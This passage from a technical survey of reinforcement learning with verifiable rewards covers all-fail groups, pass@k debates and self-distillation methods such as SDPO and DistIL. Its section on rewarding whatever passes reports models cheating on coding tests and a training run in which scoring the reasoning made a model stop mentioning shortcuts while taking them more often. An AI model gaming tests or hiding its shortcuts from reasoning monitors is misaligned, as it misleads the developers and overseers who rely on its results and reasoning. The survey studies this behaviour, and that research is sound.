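All-fail groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run with 16 attempts per problem in which nearly 45% of groups had no passes early on and about 35% had none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-fail problems and a model's performance across training checkpoints. This doesn't establish that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model produces more all-fail groups anyway.

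The failures in such a group can differ a lot. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one programming problem. Four used up their limit of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed run. The other three kept running code until they reached the eight-turn limit, and settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong quantities. A person could give different advice on each kind of failure, but GRPO gives all eight attempts an advantage of zero.

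### Remedies and their costs

A larger group is more likely to contain a pass. At *p* = 0.01, it takes 69 attempts to get an even chance of at least one. But a group of 64 uses as much compute as eight groups of 8 and contains the same number of passes on average, so larger groups mainly help when the developer wants a signal from a particular hard task. *Train Less, Learn More* argues for varying the number of attempts, because a fixed number wastes compute on groups where every attempt gets the same result.

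A developer can also drop these groups and sample new tasks until the batch is full. If every attempt fails in 40% of groups, filling the batch takes at least 1.7 times as many groups as it would if none were dropped. The model still has to generate the discarded attempts, and it learns nothing from the tasks it most needs to practise.

Choosing easier tasks avoids some of this waste. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and only 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, so tasks of medium difficulty provide the most contrast. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, with the same number of attempts, medium tasks gave the best average results for all three models tested. But medium tasks become easy as the model improves, so the developer has to keep measuring difficulty. When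 95% of attempts pass, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no failure and again have no effect. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses this by starting new attempts from the opening of a rare failed one, which makes the model more likely to fail again.

When a model never solves a task, a developer can bring in outside help. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a paper on long agent tasks, lists as options revising failed attempts with the known answer and using outside guidance to suggest actions the model rarely tries. In *Distill Where You Fail*, a stronger model teaches the model only on problems where every attempt in the group failed. These methods can work well, but they require a stronger model or known answers, and frontier developers may have neither.

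Scores for intermediate steps can separate one failure from another without a teacher. If one failed program compiles and earns 0.2 while the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +0.175, and training makes it more probable. This might be a useful step towards a correct program, but it also reinforces a wrong one. *CoRPO* (2025) considers this a flaw in GRPO, because an attempt gets a positive advantage merely for being less bad than the rest of its group.

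Partial credit can also hide a lack of progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. Before training, the average reward on validation problems was only 0.022. To give the model something to learn from, the reward included partial credit for programs that built but didn't verify. The reward on training problems kept rising, but results on held-out problems began to diverge from it. The researchers concluded that the higher reward didn't show that the model had gotten better at writing verified programs.

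### Learning from failures alone

A model can improve even when it is trained only on its failures. Zhu, Xia and colleagues gave each failure a fixed reward of −1 and ignored the passes. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 256. It often matched GRPO and outperformed it at 256 attempts.

To see how this works, suppose that at some point in the median function the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the faulty line, 0.3 to a check for even length and 0.1 to something useless. The attempt with the faulty line fails. Training then changes the model's raw scores for the three options, before the model converts them to probabilities, in these proportions:

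- **Faulty line:** −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24
- **Check for even length:** 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18
- **Useless option:** 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06

When a failed attempt is penalized, the alternative that the model already considered most likely gains the most probability. The failure shows only that this attempt was wrong, and the model's existing knowledge determines which alternatives gain. Rewarding a pass takes the most probability from the likeliest alternatives, which may also be right.

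If that explanation is correct, learning from failures should work badly when the model has no good alternatives. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this. In domains where models were already strong, training on failures alone or passes alone produced clear gains. In domains where they were weak, such as logic puzzles, training on failures alone brought no noticeable improvement, and training on passes alone worked better.

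Some failures may be more useful than others. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. They found that the model had been less certain near the beginning of failed attempts at problems it later solved than in failed attempts at problems it kept failing. So when every attempt at a problem failed, they ranked the attempts by how much of the uncertainty came early, and penalised those with the most early uncertainty more heavily, on the theory that the model still had other options there. Pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about three problems in 2024 and two in 2025.

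Many of the sudden jumps from unsolved to solved may have been luck in sampling. In one comparison, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved.

A crude penalty for failure can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. *PGPO* (2026) tested a reward of −10 for failure on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, using a method that also compares individual steps. The penalty created differences between failed attempts, but success fell from 90.2% to 50.5% on familiar kinds of task and from 84.8% to 39.4% on unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method, which raised success, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the outcomes of many attempts to estimate how promising each shared situation is.

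The source of the failures also matters. *ReflectRL* (2026) had a model reflect on failed attempts during training, and gradually withdrew the attempts until the model worked from the task alone. Failures by expert models helped the most, the model's own failures helped a little, and failures by weaker models made the model worse. An expert's failed attempt presumably contains many correct steps, so part of the benefit probably comes from learning those steps. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds failures to groups in which every attempt passed. Attempts that the model had failed from start to finish worked better for this than correct reasoning with a wrong answer added at the end.

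*Learning from Failures* (2026) turns a model's failed attempts into new tasks. The model has to correct each attempt, and the verifier scores the correction. Near misses are easier to correct than hopeless attempts, so this method distinguishes failures that GRPO would treat alike. It improved pass@k and the model's ability to correct mistakes. In some tasks, developers can instead relabel a failure as a success at a different goal.

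### New abilities or existing ones made more frequent

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at producing solutions it could already find. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models often solved more problems than their starting models when both had few attempts per problem, but fewer when both had many. This suggests that training makes a model produce its common solutions more often and lose some rare ones.

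A simple theory in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) predicts such a loss. It treats a model as choosing among solution strategies that it shares across all problems. Suppose strategy A solves 90% of problems and strategy B solves the other 10%. A model that uses A on 90% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 82%, and with 100 attempts it solves practically everything. If training raises the use of A to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@100 falls to 91%. The loss occurs only if the model can't tell which problems need which strategy. If it learned to match strategies to problems, both figures would rise.

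Small experiments have given conflicting results. In *What Broke & Why*, training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop may be a single problem, from 20 to 19 out of 30. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through training on school arithmetic and saw pass@1 rise from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain is about three problems out of 128.

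Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, provides much better statistics. Of nine published models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported early gain and later loss, and that result disappeared after correction for multiple tests. With an 8,000-token limit, one starting model ran out of room in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in only 12.2%, so the comparison partly measured how briefly each model answered.

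On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two larger models did not. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with four versions of GRPO. All four resulting models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

Yang's explanation is that training affects equally hard problems very differently. Before training, the model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training improved the model's performance on hard problems. The losses came from the 2 to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the model had settled on one wrong answer.

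*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that training on pass-or-fail verdicts rarely produces new abilities. It compares 20 published models with the models they started from and divides each improvement into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. Under tight limits, most of the improvement came from finishing, which training rewards early on because an unfinished answer earns nothing. When the limit left enough room, most came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up. All 20 models started from systems that could already reason at length, which left less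 for training to add.

The best recent evidence that RLVR can give a model new abilities comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-weight model learned to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% before RLVR and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With only eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The starting model was still closing the gap at 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of the 33 problems with more, but running that many would be impractical.

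Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts, so a set of 256 attempts would almost always contain no successes. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it completes the long task 11% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a new ability because the model can now carry out a chain of reasoning that it couldn't before. A critic could reply that the model already had every step. A language model gives some probability to almost any answer, so pass@k can't show whether a solution was absent or just extremely rare.

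Studies of the models' internal activity haven't settled the question either. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect arithmetic errors from this activity, and the classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. But the study covered only one small model, and it could have missed an early change because the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive at first and became active during training, but such features don't necessarily let the model solve new problems.

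The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RLVR mainly improves what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. That seems about right, and it fits with GRPO, which needs at least one pass to reinforce. Cai and colleagues tested what happens when a teacher supplies the missing solutions. They sorted problems by how many attempts each of five models needed to solve them, up to 256. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on worked solutions to 20 problems near its limit, then continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Sorting alone could take hundreds of attempts per problem.

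### Rewarding whatever passes

Training on verdicts rewards a shortcut that passes as much as a correct solution. A program that passes the tests by returning 2.5 whenever the input is [1, 2, 3, 4] earns the same +0.875 as a correct median function. On a hard task, shortcuts may be easier to find than correct solutions. If 1% of attempts are correct and 5% pass by a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut in five out of six passing attempts.

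Cheating learned on one kind of task can carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* trained models with RLVR in a simple test environment, then gave them harder programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, and for two other models the figure was 10%. These rates were lower than on HumanEval, where cheating is easier.

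Researchers measure a model's tendency to cheat directly by giving it impossible tasks, where they have altered the tests to contradict the instructions so that only a cheating program can pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then gave it impossible tasks it hadn't seen. Some versions had first gone through character training, which tries to give a model stable values, but they still learned to cheat.

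Commercial models cheat on such tasks too, though newer ones seem to do it less. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, gives a cheating rate on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These figures don't show which part of training made the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to find out, by measuring how much each training pressure makes a trait more common.

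A penalty for shortcuts has to depend on something the training program can detect, such as a mention of the shortcut in the model's written reasoning. Suppose four attempts all pass by the same shortcut, two of them mention it, and each mention lowers the reward by 0.5. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the attempts that don't mention the shortcut get an advantage of +0.25 and those that do get −0.25. Training on these rewards makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut but no less likely to take it.

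Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a very similar result from a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that scoring the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

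## Training a model on explanations of failure

When all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, even if the verifier returned eight different error messages. Self-distillation uses those messages. A model that has just read "Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3" is more likely to handle lists of even length correctly, and training can teach it to do so without the message.

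### Re-scoring an attempt with feedback in view

The version that other researchers have examined most closely is self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a task, with only the task in its prompt.
2. The verifier runs the attempts and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test.
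3. The training program writes a second prompt for each attempt, containing the task and some feedback. If another attempt in the group passed, the program can include that sibling as a correct solution.
4. With the second prompt in view, the model goes through its original attempt again. It writes nothing new, but at each position it calculates how probable every possible next token would now be.
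5. The program adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions from the task alone move towards these revised predictions.

Researchers call the model with the feedback the *teacher* and the model without it the *student*, although they are essentially the same model with different prompts. Step 4 adds little time, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

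If *f* is the feedback, SDPO minimises the loss

*L*(θ) = Σ_*t* KL(π_θ(· | *x*, *y*_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | *x*, *f*, *y*_<t))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The program treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the model ignore feedback.

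Minimising this loss amounts to giving every possible token *a* at every position its own advantage:

*A*_*t*(*a*) = log[π_θ(*a* | *x*, *f*, *y*_<t) / π_θ(*a* | *x*, *y*_<t)]

Take the three options from the earlier median example, and treat each as a single token. Suppose the counterexample changes their probabilities as follows:

| Option | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
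| Faulty line | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| Check for even length | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 |
| Something useless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

This calculation doesn't require a passing attempt, so SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed. It also separates the mistake from the rest of the program. The opening line `def median(xs):` is about equally probable with and without the feedback, so its advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give it the same advantage as the faulty line. In a real example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, then gave it the feedback "Don't include n." The probabilities dropped mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

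No verifier checks the revised predictions, so if the model misreads an error message, training reinforces the misreading. The teacher can also drift as the weights change. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current weights for the teacher, training eventually broke down and accuracy on their coding benchmark peaked at 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when the teacher was a copy whose weights slowly followed the student's.

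### Results on coding problems

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

SDPO's lead over GRPO could come from the extra information in the feedback, from the separate advantage for each token, or from both. To test this, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both helped.

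They also varied what the teacher saw:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful sibling attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error output alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although the GRPO run was somewhat longer. The large gain came from combining error output with successful siblings. According to the published prompt template, the program includes error output only when no attempt in the group has passed. If so, the two complement each other because siblings help on tasks the model sometimes solves, while error output helps on tasks where every attempt in the group fails.

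Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered performance by almost four points, probably because the teacher anchored on it. With the failed program in the prompt, the teacher's new program produced the same output as the failed one in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without it. Students trained with the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt also became less varied in their choice of tokens.

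SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand feedback, and small models gained little from it. It was only slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, and worse with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weighted mixture of the two methods' advantage estimates worked better for Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse than pure SDPO for larger models. The small models' results fit the repair experiments, in which small models often failed to use an error message they were given.

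### The test reused the training problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems using half of each problem's tests, then measured accuracy on the same problems with all the tests. This shows whether a program that passes the visible tests also passes hidden ones, but not whether the model has got better at programming.

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with the problems divided into two halves, one for training and one for testing. They trained three models for 200 steps, four times with each method. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

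| Model | SDPO: training problems, unseen tests | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO greatly improved the models on the problems they had practised, even on unseen tests for those problems, but none of that improvement carried over to new problems. The models had apparently learned correct solutions to particular problems. They also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than models trained with GRPO, as one would expect from memorisation.

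The original result does hold up on the training problems. After 80 steps, roughly the length of the original experiment, Qwen3-8B again scored higher on unseen tests for these problems with SDPO than with GRPO, 44.1% to 41.2%. On new problems, SDPO was already behind GRPO, 30.1% to 33.3%, and no better than the untrained model, which scored 30.6%. With longer training, GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems for both Qwen models, though not for Olmo.

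The held-out half contains only about 65 problems, so GRPO's gains amount to two or three problems each, and SDPO's half-point loss with Qwen3-14B is well within the noise. The ten-point loss with Olmo is harder to attribute to noise. A training set of 65 problems also makes memorisation easy. A developer would normally train on thousands, and this experiment can't show whether SDPO would generalise with that much data.

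The gains from self-distillation can carry over to new questions of the same kind. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, this time keeping the test questions out of training. The feedback was another, successful attempt at the same question, with no error messages. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated these experiments with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on new questions from the same field rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly ahead in chemistry and clearly behind in tool use, and it learned faster at first in three of the five fields.

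Training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other fields by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. After SDPO training on physics, average accuracy at tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though results varied widely between runs.

### Does the teacher use what it sees?

Adhinarta and colleagues next asked whether the extra information matters at all, using a related method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher also had the advantage of running in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before answering, while the student ran with that mode off.

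They separated the two by giving some teachers the solution to a different problem and others no solution. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three mathematics contests, with the student's thinking mode off:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher thinking | Teacher not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

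The untrained model scored 19.3%, so nearly all the gain came from imitating a teacher that reasoned at length. The right solution was no more useful than an irrelevant one. This is a serious problem for OPSD. The finding is less relevant to SDPO on code, where the teacher sees an error message or a sibling program and different kinds of feedback did lead to different results, at least on the training problems.

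In the last test, Adhinarta and colleagues estimated which direction of change in the model's weights would most increase success on held-out problems. They then compared it with the direction in which each method first changes the weights. Each direction is a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If the similarity is positive, a small enough step along the method's gradient increases success on those problems.

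On coding problems with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. It was also lower for SDPO with the other two models, though with Qwen3-14B the margin of error was larger than the difference. SDPO's gradients hardly varied from run to run, while GRPO's varied a lot. So SDPO's signal was as precise as its designers wanted, but it didn't point towards better performance on new problems.

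This test is weaker evidence than the held-out scores because it covers only the first step of training. Adhinarta and colleagues measured 24 versions of OPSD on Qwen models, and all had negative similarity, yet some later raised scores on new problems by 14 points or more. The researchers attribute those gains to copied thinking style, but a bad first direction evidently doesn't rule out a good final result.

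### Training on the problem to be solved

When the only aim is to solve one particular problem, it doesn't matter that the model learned only that problem. A mathematician who wants one proof, or a company that needs one faster algorithm, can train a copy of the model on the task, keep the solution and throw the copy away.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO in this way on 19 hard LiveCodeBench questions. For nine of them, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution within 64 attempts. For each question, SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts. They compared it with independent attempts and with a long conversation in which the model saw the feedback on its earlier attempts but not the attempts themselves, because including them made the results substantially worse.

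Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO solved the nine hardest questions in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for the conversation. GRPO could not have started learning on most of these questions. SDPO was the only method to solve one of them, which took 321 attempts in its fastest run. On 15 of the 19 questions, the initial model never wrote a correct program after reading the feedback once, but it eventually solved some of them after many small updates.

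The comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on few successes. With nine questions and five runs of each, 53.2% is about 24 successes in 45 runs, and 35.6% is 16. The researchers estimated the 41.5% for independent sampling from 2,944 attempts per question, and it is exactly what results from one success on each of four questions and none on the other five. Slightly better or worse luck would have changed that estimate considerably.

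The threefold reduction in attempts applies only to reaching a 22% success rate on the hardest questions. If a failed run counts as 2,750 attempts, SDPO used about a fifth fewer attempts than independent sampling on average, and it used more on eight of the 19 questions. These counts exclude the compute for updating the weights.

The objection about reused problems therefore does not undermine this result, and one of Adhinarta and colleagues' findings supports it. Most of SDPO's gains on the training problems carried over to unseen tests of those problems, so a program found this way is likely to be a real solution. Their finding about variety is more worrying here, because a model that settles on one approach early will keep retrying it, even if it is wrong. SDPO can also damage other skills, so a developer should restore the original weights before starting the next task.

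### Losing expressions of doubt

In Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use experiments, models trained with SDPO wrote less than a third as much as those trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model took 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

In mathematics, the same change can be harmful. "Wait" often marks the point where a model notices a mistake and turns back, and a teacher that can see the solution has no reason to turn back. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this by counting ten words such as "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check". They gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, with different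 amounts of help:

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Mean tokens | Mean doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model expressed less doubt as it received more information. This is reasonable when the model can see the answer, but in self-distillation the student learns to sound equally sure without seeing it.

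Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. The first set hardly changed its results, but the second cut its score on the AIME 2024 contest from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on the much easier MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Since both sets contained only correct answers, the damage came from how the answers were written. However, the answers written with the solution in view were only a sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of including less reasoning in general.

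SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions as feedback, it lowered the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the drop smaller. When Qwen3-8B was trained with its thinking mode off, GRPO made the answers longer and more hesitant and the training score rose quickly, while SDPO made them shorter and the score rose slowly.

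Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the range of tasks. The model needs to hesitate on unfamiliar problems, but it can skip this when the test questions closely resemble the training questions. That would also explain why Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO worked within a subject but failed outside it.

The teachers in the mathematics experiments saw full solutions. An error message reveals much less, so by the same reasoning it should suppress less doubt. That would favor training on diagnoses over training on answers, but these experiments don't test it.

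### Learning from written critiques

In SDPO, the teacher only re-scores the old attempt. The alternative is to have the model write a better attempt and learn from it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for feedback that is available during training but not when people use the model. A critic reads the model's first answer and writes up to 200 words on what is wrong with it, and the model then tries again with the critique in its context.

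Applying GRPO to the whole exchange, the obvious approach, mostly taught the model to use critiques well. On most tasks, its first answers were about as good as with ordinary GRPO. Song and colleagues therefore propose two methods for improving the first answer.

One of them trains the model to produce its revised answer directly from the original task. If *y*_1, …, *y*_*G* are the first answers in a group, *y*′_*i* is a revised answer and *R* is the reward, the advantage of the revised answer is

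*A*_*i* = *R*(*y*′_*i*) − (*R*(*y*_1) + … + *R*(*y*_*G*))/*G*

A revision's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the *first* answers. Suppose one of eight first attempts at the median function passes, and critiques lead to correct revisions of the other seven. Each revision then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. GRPO would subtract the mean reward of the revisions instead, which would give each an advantage of zero even though every critique worked.

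The revised answers come from a model that has seen a critique, so an exact calculation would weight each one by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. On AIME 2024 problems, the two probabilities of a whole answer typically differed by a factor of more than 10^61, which makes the weights unusable in training. Song and colleagues leave the weights out and accept some bias. In their tests, this worked better than limiting the weights to a narrow range. Unlike SDPO, the method still needs some successes, because every advantage is zero if all the first answers and all the revisions fail.

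The other method adds a loss, −log π_θ(*c* | *x*, *y*), that trains the model to predict the critique *c* of an answer *y*, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the exchange. The model can then learn from every failure, whether or not the revision succeeds. Song and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard tasks. A model that passes a fraction ε of its attempts needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get a reliable signal from rewards alone, but it gets a critique on every attempt.

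They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods and tested it on first answers, without critiques:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on the whole exchange | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (mazes) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix (grids) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
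| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

For each puzzle, the researchers generated 20,000 examples and held out 200 for testing. For the mathematics scores in the table, they trained on a separate collection, DeepMath. The puzzle results are therefore much better evidence than SDPO's coding score, although the test puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles. In mathematics, where training and test problems differ more, the gain over GRPO was 4 to 8 points on MATH-500 and less than one problem on AIME.

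Under ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every maze. In one case, the critic pointed out that it could move down from a particular square, and the model then found the path.

Song and colleagues also tested the method of learning from revisions with each critique replaced by a one-sentence verdict on whether the model's previous answer was correct. First answers were clearly less accurate than with critiques, on both the logic puzzles and mathematics. Since everything else in the training stayed the same, this is the cleanest evidence so far that the content of an explanation can improve what a model learns.

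But the critic was Qwen3-235B, a model with almost 30 times as many weights as the learner. Its critiques pass on some of its skill, and the baselines didn't include training the small model directly on the large one's answers. A frontier developer has no larger model to use as a critic. Error messages from a compiler or a test suite don't depend on a larger model, but they don't explain where an argument went wrong.

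### A guarantee of improvement

None of this establishes that moving a student towards a better-informed teacher has to help. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that with SDPO's loss it can do the opposite, even when the teacher is better on average. Their example has three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below are chosen to illustrate it, and the last two columns give the rate at which each probability starts to change:

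| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO's loss | Change with DistIL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | +0.08 | +0.59 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | −0.60 | −0.88 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | +0.52 | +0.29 |
| Average reward | | 0.455 | 0.605 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

SDPO's loss depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for an answer. It strongly lowers the probability of the mediocre answer, which the student gives far more often than the teacher does. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already gives it ten times as often as the excellent one.

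DistIL, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, instead minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ_*t* Σ_*a* π_T(*a* | *s*_*t*) log π_θ(*a* | *s*_*t*)

where π_T is the teacher and *s*_*t* is the task plus the tokens written so far. Each token gains in proportion to the teacher's probability for it, so the student moves straight towards the teacher. The approach comes from DAgger, a method from 2011 in which a learner acts for itself and an expert shows what it should have done in each situation it reached. DistIL needs only samples from the teacher, so the expert could also be a person or a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

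DistIL also differs from SDPO in how it assigns credit to early decisions. Suppose a program starts with an unsuitable algorithm, and this causes a problem 50 lines later. The teacher may assign the first line a high probability and differ from the student only once the problem appears. SDPO would then correct the later lines but not the first. DistIL averages the cross-entropy over everything that follows a token and counts the result against that token. In a test on materials science questions, removing this term made the results worse and less stable. However, the term may steer the model away from open-ended reasoning, because cross-entropy is also high wherever the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

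The guarantee is that a single update changes the average reward *J* as follows:

*J*(new) = *J*(old) + ηΔ + *O*(η²)

Here η is the size of the step and Δ is the teacher's average reward minus the student's. If the teacher is better and the step is small enough, the student improves. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- **A better teacher:** Δ must be positive. On most of Hübotter and colleagues' hardest questions, the teacher at first solved nothing, so Δ was zero and the guarantee would have promised nothing.
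- **An idealised step:** the update must be a small natural-gradient step, which measures its size by the change in the model's probabilities and not in its weights. The experiments used a more practical approximation.
- **Fixed situations:** the partial answers that the student encounters must stay the same during the update. This leaves out the credit for early decisions, so the result covers only part of the method.
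- **A reachable teacher:** one change to the weights must be able to move the model towards the teacher everywhere at once. Agrawal and colleagues consider this mild for large models, but all tasks share the same weights, and a change that suits one may not suit another.

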